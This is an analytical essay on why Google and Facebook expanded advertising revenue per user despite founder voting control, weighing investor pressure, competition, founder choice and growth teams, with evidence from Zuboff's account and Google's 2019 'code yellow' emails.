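# Why Google and Facebook Intensified Advertising, and What That Predicts for AI Labs

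## What needs explaining, and what are the rival explanations?

Google and Facebook are ad platforms, services that cost their users little or nothing and earn money by selling advertisers access to those users' attention. Google started in 1998 as a search engine, and Alphabet has been its parent company since 2015. Facebook started in 2004 as a social network for students. The company renamed itself Meta in 2021 and also owns Instagram and WhatsApp. Google and Facebook became the two largest advertising businesses of their time.

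The founders of Google and Facebook seemed unlikely to build large advertising businesses. As graduate students, Larry Page and Sergey Brin had warned that advertising would bias a search engine, and Mark Zuckerberg put Facebook's growth ahead of ad sales in its early years. All three held shares with extra votes, which kept outside investors from outvoting them. If they distrusted advertising and nobody outside could overrule them, why did they go on to sell so much of it? Perhaps investors pressed them anyway, or competition for users' attention left them little choice. Perhaps they wanted money for their own projects, or their companies had set up teams that increased advertising step by step. Several AI labs have also given foundations, trusts or founders the power to keep investors from setting the company's course. Whether that power limits advertising depends on which of these explanations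 is right for Google and Facebook.

Advertising revenue has grown greatly at both companies. Google took in $961.8 million in 2003, the year before it went public, and about 95% of that came from advertising, according to Tech Monitor (2004). Its revenue for 2004 was $3.2 billion, according to ClickZ's *Google Hits Record Revenue Levels*. The real increase was smaller, because the 2004 figure includes money that Google passed on to partner sites carrying its ads and the 2003 figure does not. Advertising alone brought in $264.6 billion in 2024 and $294.7 billion in 2025, according to Alphabet's annual report, *Form 10-K*. Facebook's advertising revenue was $1.87 billion in 2010 and $4.28 billion in 2012, the year it went public, according to its *Summary of Significant Accounting Policies*. Meta (2026) reported advertising revenue of $160.6 billion for 2024 and $196.2 billion for 2025.

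### Measuring intensification

Part of this growth came simply from having more users. The harder part to explain is intensification, meaning a rise in advertising revenue per user. An identity separates the two:

revenue = users × time per user × ads per unit of time × price per ad

The equation holds by definition. Dividing both sides by the number of users gives revenue per user as the product of the last three terms, so intensification has to come from more time, more ads in that time, or higher prices. Ads per unit of time depend on ad load, the number or share of ads among the items a user sees. Someone who scrolls past 200 items an hour at an ad load of 10% sees 20 ads an hour. Closer targeting enters the equation mostly through the price, because advertisers will pay more to reach people who are more likely to buy.

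Suppose a platform has 100 million users who each spend 10 hours a month on it and see 20 ads an hour, and advertisers pay half a cent per ad. The platform earns $1 per user each month, or $100 million in total. If time per user rises by a quarter to 12.5 hours, ads per hour rise by a quarter to 25, and the price per ad rises by 28% to 0.64 cents, monthly revenue per user becomes 12.5 × 25 × $0.0064 = $2, or $200 million in total. Revenue doubles without any new users, even though none of the three factors rises by more than 28%.

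The terms also affect one another. Suppose the same platform raises its ads from 20 to 25 an hour and users respond by cutting their time from 10 hours a month to 8. They still see 200 ads a month, so the platform has annoyed them without showing them any more ads. More ads can also lower the price of each one, since advertisers have more space to choose from. Even a company that cares only about profit therefore has a reason to limit how many ads it shows.

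Meta's results for 2025 fit the identity closely. Meta delivered 12% more ads than in 2024 and charged 9% more for each, so its advertising revenue rose 22% (1.12 × 1.09 ≈ 1.22). Daily users rose 7%, so revenue per user grew by about 14%, roughly a third of it from more ads per person and the rest from higher prices. (The split is approximate because user growth is measured from December to December, while the other figures cover whole years.) Growth has since depended more on price. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta showed 10% more ads than a year earlier at prices 14% higher, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026).

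The comparison over a longer period is rougher, but advertising revenue per user clearly rose. In the last quarter of 2013 Meta, then still called Facebook, earned $2.34 billion from advertising and had 1.23 billion monthly users, or about $1.90 each. For the last quarter of 2025, heise online's *Meta cashes in* gives $16.56 per user, but that figure covers all revenue and counts only daily users, so comparing it with $1.90 would exaggerate the rise. Meta's advertising revenue for that quarter was $58.1 billion. Even if all of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people had been users, that would be about $7 each, more than three times the 2013 figure.

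Google needs a slightly different version of the identity because it charges for most search ads by the click. In 2025 paid clicks rose 6% and the cost per click rose 7%, which together account for the 13% growth in Alphabet's search advertising. Without a matching count of users, outsiders cannot tell how much of this growth was intensification. Alphabet attributes it to more searches, more spending by advertisers and better ad formats. Since 2004, Google's advertising revenue has grown mostly on its own sites. In the last quarter of that year it earned $530 million on its own sites and $490 million on partners' sites. By 2025 partners' sites brought in only a tenth of its advertising revenue, and the number of ads shown there was falling.

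This kind of identity shows which term rose, but not why. A higher price per click may mean better targeting, but Alphabet also lists exchange rates and the mix of devices and countries among the factors that affect it, and these can change without any decision by the company.

### What the founders' votes could and could not do

In a dual-class share structure, some shares, usually the founders', carry more votes than others, so a small stake can hold a majority of the votes. If a company has 100 shares, of which 13 carry ten votes each and 87 carry one, the 13 shares have 130 of the 217 votes, or about 60%. With these voting weights, the ten-vote shares hold a majority whenever they make up more than one eleventh of all shares, about 9%.

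Alphabet is close to the imaginary company. In January 2026 it had 837 million shares with ten votes each, 5,822 million with one vote and 5,438 million with none. The ten-vote shares were just under 13% of the voting stock but carried 59% of the votes. Page and Brin owned 89.3% of the ten-vote shares, which gave them 52.7% of the votes. They therefore controlled the company through ten-vote shares that made up about 6% of its total stock.

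Page and Brin explained the arrangement in Google's *Founders' IPO Letter* (2004), before the company's shares began trading. They argued that outside pressure too often tempts companies to sacrifice long-term opportunities for quarterly results, and they told new investors to expect little influence through voting. Immediately after the offering, Page, Brin and Eric Schmidt, then chief executive, were to hold only 37.6% of the votes, while executives and directors as a group would hold 61.4%. New shareholders could not outvote the insiders, but at that point the founders still needed support from other insiders. Zuckerberg had firmer control, with a majority of Facebook's votes from its listing onwards.

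In the 2004 letter, Page and Brin described advertising as Google's principal source of revenue and defended it as a way to offer most services free. They promised ads that were "relevant and useful rather than intrusive and annoying". By then they distrusted a certain kind of advertising rather than advertising in general. The main question for the years after 2004 is therefore why the amount of advertising kept growing, rather than why Google sold ads at all, and whether the founders' conditions still held as it grew.

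### Four causal claims and a baseline

Each explanation is useful only if it implies that something would have gone differently without the supposed cause.

Investor pressure is the influence that those who supply capital have on managers through votes, funding, the share price or public demands. This explanation holds that Google and Facebook would have sold less advertising if their investors had been content with lower returns. Extra votes for founders limit only the pressure that comes through voting, because shareholders who cannot replace the directors can still sell their shares or refuse to buy new ones.

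The competition-for-attention explanation is that rivals for users' time forced Google and Facebook to intensify advertising. A platform that is losing hours to a competitor must spend more on features, content or distribution, and advertising pays for it. Alphabet, for example, paid $59.9 billion in 2025 to partner sites and to the browser makers, phone makers and mobile carriers that send searches its way. But competition could just as easily reduce advertising, because users who have alternatives will tolerate fewer ads. That is why the invented platform above lost by showing more. Testing this explanation therefore requires establishing whether competition increases or reduces advertising before estimating by how much.

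The founder-choice explanation is that the founders sold more advertising because they wanted what it paid for, and their votes left them free to do so. Google's behavior gives this some support. Page and Brin wrote in 2004 that they would fund projects with a 10% chance of earning a billion dollars over the long term. Helft's *Google* (2014) lists self-driving cars and the $3.2 billion purchase of Nest Labs, a maker of home devices, among the investments Page had insisted on. If the explanation is right, founders with the same votes but less expensive ambitions would have stopped increasing advertising earlier.

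The last of the four explanations concerns growth teams, units within the company that use data and experiments to raise a chosen measure, such as the number of active users. On this explanation, the teams and the habits they spread produce many small increases that no founder or investor decided on as a whole. Page and Brin had noticed something similar by 2004. They expected to put most of their resources into search and advertising, and observed that most employees drift towards incremental improvements in the core business anyway. Under the identity, a team that only recruits users raises revenue without intensifying anything. To count as a cause of intensification, it has to raise time spent, ads or prices, or help others in the company do so.

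All four accounts have to beat a simpler one, in which any company with a profitable opportunity takes it. On this baseline, advertising grew because audiences, technology and advertisers' budgets made it more profitable, and the founders' opinions and the distribution of votes made little difference. Facebook's first years on the stock market show why the baseline is hard to beat. The company went public in May 2012, and in the last quarter of 2013 its advertising revenue was 76% higher than a year before. Over the same year, the share of advertising revenue that came from mobile phones rose from about 23% to 53%, so phones supplied roughly nine tenths of the increase. A private company would have wanted this profitable new place for ads too, so the fact that the growth followed the listing is not enough to show whether investors' influence or the new opportunity explains it.

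The table sets out what each explanation predicts about a company's advertising revenue per user.

| Explanation | Timing | Differences between companies | Without the supposed cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor pressure | Rises after funding tightens, the share price falls or shareholders make demands | Higher where investors have more votes or the company needs more of their money | Lower, even with the same founders and market |
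| Competition for attention | Rises after rivals take users' time | Higher where users have close substitutes | Lower for a platform with no serious rival |
| Founder choice | Rises when controlling founders take on expensive projects | Varies with founders' aims, even where their voting power is the same | Lower under founders who want less, whatever investors ask for |
| Growth teams | Rises in many small steps after the company adopts a team and a measure | Higher where staff are rewarded for raising time spent or revenue | Lower, even with the same owners and rivals |
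| Profit-seeking baseline | Rises when audiences, technology or advertisers' demand make it pay | Similar wherever the opportunity is similar, whoever owns the company | About the same if any of the other four causes is absent |

The most informative cases are those where a row's prediction differs from the baseline's. If a company leaves a clearly profitable advertising opportunity unused for years, the baseline does not easily explain it, and the owners' aims are a natural place to look for the reason. If companies with very different owners all take such an opportunity at about the same time, the other rows have little left to explain.

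### How the causes combine

The causes have separate rows in the table, but they may be connected. The most important link is between founders and investors, and it comes from funding need, the gap between what a company spends and what it earns. A founder with a majority of the votes can approve any project, but if the project costs more than the business brings in, someone has to supply the rest. People who buy shares or lend money will judge the company by the profits they expect, which for Google and Facebook come mainly from advertising. Investors can therefore have a lot of influence without winning any votes, because the founder wants their money.

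Both companies have recently moved into this position. Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment in equipment and buildings, was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, despite a profit of $26.2 billion. The company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, a form of debt (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). In 2025, by contrast, it bought back $45.4 billion of its own shares. Meta's free cash flow also turned negative, at minus $2.12 billion, while it spent $34.9 billion on investment, largely for AI. It plans to create a class of non-voting shares in January 2027 to pay for investment, acquisitions and staff without changing its voting structure (Xinhua, 2026, *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct*). Zuckerberg can therefore raise money without giving up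 control, provided that people want the shares.

None of this proves that the need for money has led to more advertising. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's cost per click rose 4% in the same quarter, a slower rise than in 2025. Outside capital can also have the opposite effect, because investors willing to cover losses allow a company to put off selling ads. Their withdrawal may then lead the company to start selling them.

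This makes it hard to separate the founders' influence from the investors'. If an ambitious founder expands advertising to raise capital, the expansion would not have happened with a less ambitious founder or with investors who asked for nothing in return, so assigning a percentage to either would mean little. Cases where only one influence was present are more useful: founders who needed money before they had public shareholders, or shareholders who made demands of a founder who did not need their money.

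## Did investors push Google into advertising after the dot-com crash?

Google's founders objected to advertising before they started the company. Brin and Page (1998) wrote *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* while still at Stanford University. The paper describes a prototype of Google, and an appendix discusses advertising, then the main business model for commercial search engines. They expected search engines funded by advertising to favor advertisers over users. One of their prototype's top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. They argued that a company selling phone ads on its search engine would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers.

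Brin and Page thought selling places in the search results was more insidious than showing ads, because users cannot tell which sites earned their place and which paid for it. Ordinary ads worried them too. They had noticed that one major search engine did not return a large airline's homepage to people who searched for the airline by name. The airline had bought an expensive ad linked to its name, and a better search engine would have made that ad unnecessary. They still expected some advertising to survive, since companies will always pay to promote new products or win customers from rivals. They concluded that there should be a competitive, transparent search engine in the academic world.

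### From licenses to ads

Instead they founded a company in September 1998 and planned to earn money by licensing their search technology to other websites. In June 1999 Google announced funding that included $25 million from Sequoia Capital and Kleiner Perkins, venture capital firms that buy stakes in young companies and hope to sell them later at a large profit. Michael Moritz of Sequoia and John Doerr of Kleiner Perkins joined the board, according to Google (2006), a history on the company's website. Their firms were to receive nearly 40% of the equity between them, according to InternetNews' *Google Gets Backing From Heavy Hitters*. These investors were much better placed to influence the founders than the public shareholders who arrived in 2004.

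The founders already had large commercial ambitions. Google had no business model when Doerr asked them how big it would be, and they answered $10 billion. He assumed they meant market value, but they meant annual revenue, according to Kleiner Perkins' own account of the deal.

Most dates in this paragraph come from Google's *Form S-1* (2004), filed before the company sold shares to the public. In the first quarter of 2000, Google introduced Premium Sponsorships, text ads matched to users' search queries and sold by its sales staff. Technology shares began to collapse that April. In the fourth quarter, Google launched AdWords, which let advertisers buy text ads online without a salesperson. Both programs at first charged advertisers each time an ad appeared. Eric Schmidt joined in 2001, and Google made its first annual profit that year. In early 2002, Google changed AdWords so that advertisers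 paid only when someone clicked.

| Year | Revenue ($ million) | Net profit or loss ($ million) | Cash at year-end ($ million) | Changes in how Google sold ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 0.2 | −6 | 20 | None sold yet |
| 2000 | 19 | −15 | 19 | Premium Sponsorships, then AdWords |
| 2001 | 86 | 7 | 34 | No new program |
| 2002 | 348 | 100 | 146 | Payment per click; ads beside partners' search results |
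| 2003 | 962 | 106 | 335 | Ads on partners' other pages |

Without advertising, Google would have made a large loss in 2001. Ads brought in $66.9 million that year, while licensing and other sales brought in $19.5 million and costs were $75.5 million.

### Zuboff's case for investor pressure

The most influential argument that investors caused the change comes from Shoshana Zuboff, who long taught at Harvard Business School. Zuboff's *The Discovery of Behavioral Surplus* (2019), a chapter of her book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, rests on four premises:

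1. After the crash of April 2000, many of Google's investors doubted its prospects and some threatened to withdraw their support. Doerr and Moritz thought the founders were moving too slowly.
2. The founders treated this as an emergency. Zuboff calls it a "state of exception", a term from political theory for a crisis that leaders use to justify suspending the normal rules.
3. In late 2000 the founders therefore gave up their opposition to advertising and told the small AdWords team to find ways of making more money.
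4. The team did so with records of users' behavior that Google had previously used only to improve its search engine. Zuboff calls the data left over after such improvements "behavioral surplus".

She concludes that nobody can know how else Google might have paid for itself if its investors had been less impatient. In Breckenridge's (2020) summary, Google turned to users' search histories "in panic, and by accident".

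The crash cannot explain why Google started selling ads, because Google began selling them in the first quarter of 2000 and the crash began in the second. Zuboff acknowledges that Google earned a little from early keyword ads, but she treats them as marginal. The crash could still explain why Google expanded advertising with AdWords later that year, but this depends on which of her dates is right. *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, a shorter version of her argument, puts both the crash and the growing investor pressure in 2001, after Google had launched both of its ad programs.

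Moritz's memories suggest that Google was short of money before the crash. In a passage Zuboff quotes, he recalled cash leaving Google at "a feral rate" during its first six or seven months, when it was trying to live on licensing. Zuboff thinks this describes the crisis after the crash. But those months were over by about January 2000, whether Moritz was counting from the company's founding or from his own firm's investment in June 1999. It seems more likely that the founders turned to ads because licensing was not covering costs, while investors were still enthusiastic about internet companies.

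Zuboff's most vivid evidence of investors' anger is a quotation from the journalist Steven Levy, who wrote that venture capitalists were "screaming bloody murder" and that Google might not survive. *In the Plex* (Levy, 2011) drew on two years of observing Google from the inside with its managers' full cooperation, so Levy was well placed to learn what people there remembered. But he was writing a decade after the crash, and a story in which clever founders rescue their company from frantic investors flatters Google. The quotation is good evidence that investors were angry, but weaker evidence that they asked for advertising or threatened to leave. Venture capitalists cannot normally take back money they have paid for shares, though they could have refused to invest more, pressed for a sale of the company or demanded new managers.

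There is better evidence that investors wanted new managers than that they wanted advertising. According to Zuboff, Doerr and Moritz had been pushing the founders to hire a professional chief executive who could make Google profitable. Kleiner Perkins confirms that the founders doubted they needed one and that Doerr sent them to Bill Gates, Steve Jobs and other executives for advice, though it credits the founders with leading the search. Once Schmidt arrived, he cut spending, which was also a response to financial pressure but did not require any ads.

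Zuboff gives the wrong year for Schmidt's arrival. She places his appointment as chairman a month before the April 2002 morning when Google's staff found that "Carol Brady's maiden name" had become the top search, and his promotion to chief executive in August. Battelle's *The Search* dates his move to Google to 2001. On Zuboff's dates, Schmidt arrived to deal with a financial emergency months after Google had announced a profit. Correcting the year helps her argument in one respect, since it places his hiring in the period when money was short. But it also means that the emergency had passed by 2002, the year she describes as the watershed.

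### Running out of money and being pushed

Investor pressure counts as a separate cause from Google's own need for money only if investors demanded more revenue than the company needed to keep going. If Page and Brin had owned all of Google, they would still have had to pay for staff and computers, and they would have needed revenue sooner because nobody else would have covered the early losses. OpenAI had a similar need for money in 2019, when it restructured to raise outside capital.

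Google's accounts suggest that its need for money was serious but not desperate. It lost $14.7 million in 2000, or $12.2 million before stock-based pay, which uses no cash. The $19.1 million it held at the end of the year would have covered about 19 months of losses at the lower figure, though fewer after purchases of equipment. Shareholders must also have put in roughly $19 million during the year, because equity, which is what a company owns minus what it owes, rose by $7.2 million despite the loss. According to Google's own history, careful spending had made further funding rounds unnecessary. That is consistent with the new money if it came from late payments on the 1999 round or from smaller sales of shares, and some of it may have arrived before the crash.

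The emergency also does little to explain why advertising kept growing afterward. If the founders had accepted advertising only to save the company, they could have held it at the level of late 2001, when Google announced that it was profitable. Instead, advertising revenue rose from $66.9 million in 2001 to $916.6 million in 2003, and by 2004 it made up 99% of all revenue, according to Publishers Weekly (2005). Zuboff argues that the new method created its own imperative to collect more data and sell more predictions. She may be right, but in that case the method's profits explain most of the growth, rather than the investors' threats.

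The founders may simply have wanted a profitable company. Page worried about ending up like Nikola Tesla, a brilliant inventor who died poor. Brin recalled feeling like "a schmuck" for running an unprofitable internet startup when everybody else had one too. Zuboff presents these remarks as signs that the crisis awakened a survival instinct. But Brin was talking about the boom, and before Doerr invested, the founders had told him to expect $10 billion in revenue. This is evidence that the founders' desire for revenue, at least, was their own.

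### Overture and the click-weighted auction

Google's founders had an existing model for making money from search. During the boom, the entrepreneur Bill Gross had created GoTo, later called Overture, a search engine that auctioned places in its results to advertisers, with higher places going to higher bids. Digital Riptide's *An oral history of the epic collision between journalism and digital technology* credits him with inventing paid search results. Moritz says that Page and Brin saw Overture's model, worked out how to improve it and adopted it. On this account, Google expanded advertising because a rival had shown that search advertising was profitable, which is what the profit-seeking baseline predicts.

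Google's improvement was to take account of how likely people were to click on each ad. If advertisers pay only for clicks, the expected revenue from showing an ad once is

expected revenue per showing = bid per click × chance of a click

Suppose one advertiser bids $2.00 per click and 1% of the people who see its ad click on it. Another bids $0.75, and 4% click. Overture's ranking puts the $2.00 bid first, which earns $2.00 × 0.01, or 2 cents per showing. Google's ranking puts the $0.75 bid first, because it earns $0.75 × 0.04, or 3 cents per showing. To rank first on Google, the first advertiser would have to bid more than $3.00 or write an ad that more than 1.5% of people click on.

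The example assumes that advertisers pay their full bids, but Google's ranking also earns more than Overture's if the winner pays only the lowest price that keeps it on top. Under Google's ranking, the second advertiser would then pay $0.50 per click, or an average of 2 cents per showing. Under Overture's, the first advertiser would pay $0.75 per click, or 0.75 cents per showing.

This ranking intensifies advertising without raising the ad load. Users see ads that people are more likely to want, and advertisers have a reason to make their ads relevant. Founders who distrusted advertising might have found this version acceptable for those reasons. But the ranking does not remove the conflict they described in 1998. A misleading ad can attract many clicks, and a search engine still earns less when its ordinary results are so good that nobody needs the ads.

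The new pricing also came too late to have saved the company. Google began charging per click in the first quarter of 2002, after its first profitable year, so its 2001 profit came from ads it charged for each time they were shown. The change did help Google compete. In May 2002 AOL, then a giant internet portal and previously an Overture customer, chose Google to supply search and advertising to its 34 million members. According to the *Form S-1*, charging per click also helped attract many more advertisers that year. Most of the growth in advertising revenue came from more paid clicks and more ads shown, and little came from higher fees.

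Zuboff is right that this kind of auction depends on data about behavior, because Google had to predict clicks, but predicting how often people will click on an ad does not require a profile of each person. The historian Matthew Crain argues in *Profit over Privacy* (2021) that Google's early ads used no such profiles. He writes that someone planning a trip to Yellowstone would see ads for campsites because of the words in the search, and that Google did not let advertisers target people by their browsing history until March 2009. Zuboff relies partly on a 2003 patent application in which Google's scientists described how to infer users' characteristics and target ads accordingly. The application is good evidence that Google was interested in profiling, but it does not establish that Google was already doing it. If Crain is right, Google introduced profile targeting about nine years after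 the crash, so the crash is unlikely to have been the direct cause.

### What the founders still refused

Page and Brin gave up less of their original position than Zuboff suggests. When she quotes their 1998 paper, she runs separate passages together, so that their remark that bias is very hard to detect seems to apply to all ad-funded search engines. The remark was about a search engine that secretly moves friendly companies up in its results and competitors down.

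Google still refused to sell places in its ordinary results. It borrowed Overture's auction but put its text ads next to those results. When the company prepared to go public, Mail & Guardian's *‘Google won’t be a slave to Wall Street’* (2004) noted that its site had no banner ads. The article compared Google's promise to keep its results objective, which the founders also made in their 2004 letter, to a newspaper's wall between journalism and advertising. Google also had a policy against pop-up ads, and in 2003 it added a pop-up blocker to its browser toolbar. It warned investors that removing ads with few clicks could reduce its revenue in the short term.

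These limits cost Google some revenue, at least at first, which is some evidence that the founders' views still mattered. But they also helped attract users, so a company that cared only about profit might have chosen many of them too. None of them dealt with the airline problem, since Google was now selling ads linked to the words people searched for.

### Crain's wider explanation

Several critics think Zuboff concentrates too much on a sudden change at one company. Cuéllar and Huq (2020), in *Economies of Surveillance*, dispute that the break with earlier forms of business was so sharp. Morozov (2019), in *Capitalism's New Clothes*, objects that she emphasizes surveillance at the expense of capitalism. Crain makes a similar criticism and offers a different history, in which marketers, technology startups, investors and politicians built advertising based on personal data during the 1990s.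 LSE's *Book Review* (2022) describes Crain's history as a study of path dependency, meaning that early decisions made later alternatives harder to choose.

Marketers feared that the web would let people avoid advertising, so they worked to shape it from the start. The Clinton administration left the internet's development largely to private companies. Privacy groups later asked for a law requiring companies to get users' consent before collecting their data, but the industry lobbied against it and the government let companies regulate themselves. Venture capital kept advertising companies going through heavy losses. It also funded much of the early demand for online ads, because startups bought them with their investors' money.

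The crash destroyed hundreds of these startups, and the price of online advertising fell steeply. Advertising was therefore a less obvious source of revenue for a company short of money than it may seem now. But according to Crain, nearly 5,500 companies tried online advertising for the first time in the third quarter of 2000, and many were established businesses. Google launched AdWords in the next quarter, when new advertisers were arriving even as investors became more cautious. Investor pressure and ordinary profit-seeking would both have led Google to expand its advertising then, so the timing is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

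Crain explains why advertisers and permissive laws were available to Google. He says less about why Google chose ads over more licensing in early 2000, a decision he attributes to the founders and their financiers together. He gives investors a larger role after 2004, when Google was already profitable and had public shareholders who expected it to keep growing.

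## How could the stock market press Google when its founders held the votes?

When Google went public in 2004, its new shareholders could not outvote Page, Brin and the company's other insiders. In their letter that year, the founders also promised to resist pressure from the stock market for short-term results. They declined to give earnings guidance, the profit forecasts that many companies offer investors. They compared a manager distracted by short-term targets to a dieter who steps on the scale every half hour, and criticized companies that manipulate their results to "make their quarter". They also promised to release improvements to the ad system as soon as they were ready, even if a delay would make quarterly results smoother.

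Eight years later the founders proposed a further protection. Google paid its staff partly in shares, and every new voting share slightly reduced the founders' portion of the vote. In Google's *2011 Founders' Letter*, published in April 2012, Page and Brin announced a class of shares without votes, which the company could give to employees or use to buy other companies. Shareholders would receive one new share for each one they owned, so nobody's voting power would change at first. The founders said the plan would affect control only over the very long term, but they expected it to insulate Google from short-term pressures, "whatever the source". They named Chrome, Google's web browser, as one of the long-term products the company had developed with a good deal of independence. Shareholders still had to approve the plan, but Page, Brin and Schmidt together held most of the votes.

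The new shares let Google keep paying employees partly in stock indefinitely without weakening the founders' control. Employees paid this way lose money when the share price falls, whether or not their shares carry votes, so they would continue to care about the price.

### The code yellow of February 2019

Internal emails from 2019 show in unusual detail how the stock market affected Google's managers. They became public in 2023, when the US Department of Justice and a group of states took Google to trial over its monopoly in search.

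On February 1, 2019, managers from finance and search met to discuss targets. Finance wanted the search team to aim for two million more daily desktop users in the United States and one million more in Germany. The increase was tiny next to the worldwide goal of 1.85 billion, but the sales staff's advertising quotas were based on it. One participant worried about the "optics" of a user target too low to support the revenue plan. Shashi Thakur of the search team replied that he had no way to produce an exact number of users. He added that the founders had good reason to separate search from ads, and asked whether the team could take the matter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. *Getting ridiculous* (Gomes, Fox and Thakur, 2019) contains the exchange.

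Four days later Jerry Dischler, who led the ads team, and a colleague declared a "code yellow", an internal emergency, over search revenue. In their message, which Chrome manager Darin Fisher forwarded (Fisher and Dischler (2019), in *search revenue code yellow*), they gave three reasons for the weakness. People were searching less than Google had forecast, especially on desktop computers. The ads team was launching revenue-raising changes slightly later than it had the year before. Some advertisers, including carmakers and American financial companies, were spending less than expected.

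A core team was to meet three times a week and try to deliver the quarter's revenue-raising changes before the end of February. The emergency would end once revenue had matched the forecast for at least a week and the team was on track to meet its launch targets in full. Dischler and his colleague asked the recipients not to share the news, partly because Google's managers prided themselves on not asking their teams to worry about revenue.

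Fisher guessed that Microsoft's Edge browser and the spread of Windows 10 had a lot to do with the missing searches. If he was right, the trouble began with competition for users, and the stock market affected only how urgently Google responded.

Meanwhile, the search team was arguing about a company goal to increase commercial searches, the kind advertisers pay for, by 2% in 2019. Thakur pointed out that improving the search engine could reduce the number of searches. He compared it to a shopping mall where people find what they want quickly, so they look at fewer products on each visit but come back more often. A colleague, Ellen West, then asked for the growth figure to be taken out of the published goals, because a leak might lead investors to expect that growth. The pressure continued after the figure was removed. Nick Fox, another senior manager in search, reported that Dischler was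 unhappy with the change and said the teams still had to agree on what they were trying to achieve.

Ben Gomes, the head of search, wrote on February 6 that his staff were "getting too involved with ads for the good of the product and company". He was willing to have them investigate why people were searching less, but not to have them help make up lost revenue. He worried that growth was all they were thinking about, though he thought it was good to aim for more users and more searches. He said he could still be persuaded either way about the team's role.

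Google is supposed to keep a firewall between the two teams so that the search engineers can ignore revenue, according to The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads*. Fox explained why this was hard to maintain by comparing Google to a factory whose revenue is price times quantity. The ads team was responsible for the price, or revenue per search, and the search team for the quantity, or number of searches. Once the ads team had done all it could with the price, it wanted the search team to work as hard on the quantity. Fox preferred the search team's approach. He noted that the ads team's methods had produced two and a half screens of ads on some mobile searches, but also strong revenue growth.

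### Dischler's email of May 3

The problem was still there in spring. On May 3 Dischler emailed Anil Sabharwal, who ran the Chrome team, and copied Gomes, Fox and Prabhakar Raghavan, Dischler's boss. The email, in *Important SQV Update* (Dischler, 2019), is the most direct evidence that the share price influenced decisions about Google's products.

Dischler began by noting that searches and revenue were both below plan, even though the ads team was by then ahead of schedule with its own changes. If Google missed its plan, the sales team would miss its quota for the second quarter in a row, and the company would again fall short of Wall Street's expectations, contrary to what Ruth Porat, the chief financial officer, had signaled to investors. Dischler expected the share price to fall sharply as a result. A further drop would hurt morale among employees trying to live in expensive areas, and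 the sales team would suffer as well.

Google blacked out the size of this drop in the public copy of the email, but a government lawyer accidentally read the figure aloud in court. It was $100,000, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Sealed Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 5* (2023). Dischler presumably meant the loss to one employee. Someone would need to hold $1 million in shares to lose that much from a 10% fall in the price, so he may have been thinking of fairly senior people.

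He then explained why he needed Chrome's help. The ads team was "shaking the cushions" for changes that would raise revenue, but any launched in mid or late May would affect half the quarter at most. Suppose Google was 2% short of its planned revenue for the quarter (the real figure is redacted). A change introduced at the start of the quarter would have to raise daily revenue by 2% of the planned amount to close the gap, but one introduced halfway through would have to raise it by 4%. One introduced on July 1 would add nothing to that quarter's revenue, even if it earned just as much per day.

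Ordinary profit-seeking explains this deadline less well than it explains the rest of the email. An owner interested in long-run profit would also want to recover the lost searches, but would hardly care whether the recovery began in late June or early July.

When lawyers questioned Dischler in 2023, he agreed that Google used changes to its ad system to help meet revenue targets. He said "shaking the cushions" meant looking for quality improvements that would help users as well as revenue, with reasonable trade-offs for advertisers. But he also said his goal was to get creative so that Google could try to "make our quarter". In 2004, Page and Brin had used almost the same words about companies that manipulate their accounts, a practice they wanted to avoid. Dischler did not propose that, but he was asking colleagues to change products because the quarter was ending.

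### Resistance from the Chrome team

The hardest question was whether to undo a change to Chrome's address bar, which is also a search box. The Chrome team had introduced the change about seven months earlier, with approval from all the teams involved, including ads. It had reduced searches by about as much as the teams expected. According to Sabharwal, everyone agreed that undoing it would make the browser worse for users. In one experiment, people who lost the feature complained online that they had found a bug.

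Sabharwal had been willing to undo the change, but his team quickly found other ways to increase searches, and he wanted to use those instead. He wrote that it would be hard to tell them "nice job" and then undo their work anyway. He also feared bad publicity during the week of Google's annual developer conference. He thought Google would lose far more searches in the long run if people stopped using Chrome.

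Although he defended this particular feature, he accepted the larger aim. He agreed that Chrome had to help "stop the bleeding" and had told his team to prioritize work that was good for both users and search volume. He called this a necessary cultural shift. He said that, in hindsight, he would probably have held back the original change until the team could balance it with others that increased searches. If he meant this, the pressure would affect decisions about new features even if Google never removed the old one.

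Fox gave a different reason to consider undoing the change. He roughly estimated that it was costing Google a meaningful amount of revenue every year, and he doubted that it mattered much to people's experience of Chrome. Google could probably attract more users by spending the same money in other ways. His argument had nothing to do with the share price or the end of the quarter, so Google might have considered removing the feature even without public shareholders, though perhaps with less urgency. Fox worried most that forcing the Chrome team to undo the change would cause resentment and slow their other work on increasing searches.

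The table shows where the main proposals stood when Dischler wrote on May 3.

| Proposal | Expected result | Status on May 3, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Two new kinds of search suggestion in Chrome | More searches | Approved, with release planned from May 1 |
| Placing searches higher among address-bar suggestions | More searches | Experiments about to start; release to follow if the group approved |
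| Suggestions for places | More searches | Planned for June |
| Undoing the address-bar change | More searches, but a worse browser | Put off until a meeting in mid-May; Dischler asked the group to reconsider |
| Making the search box more prominent on new tabs | More searches | An idea in Dischler's email |
| New layout for search on phones | More revenue | Search and ads teams trying to release it by the end of May |

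Most of these proposals would intensify advertising by getting people to search more often, rather than by putting more ads beside each search. The published thread ends with Dischler's email, so it doesn't show whether the Chrome team gave way on the address bar or whether the phone layout was ready in time.

### How a share price can matter without votes

Dischler worried about the share price because of how it would affect Google's employees. He did not mention any need to raise money, and nobody in these emails worried that shareholders would replace the directors or vote down a plan.

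Pay in shares is the most direct way the stock market could press Google. If the share price falls by 20%, Google has to give a new employee 25% more shares to offer the same value. Issuing non-voting shares preserves the founders' votes but still reduces their part of the company's profits. Falling pay may also lead good people to leave. This is an inference, since Dischler wrote about morale rather than resignations, but it is a likely reason for managers to care about morale.

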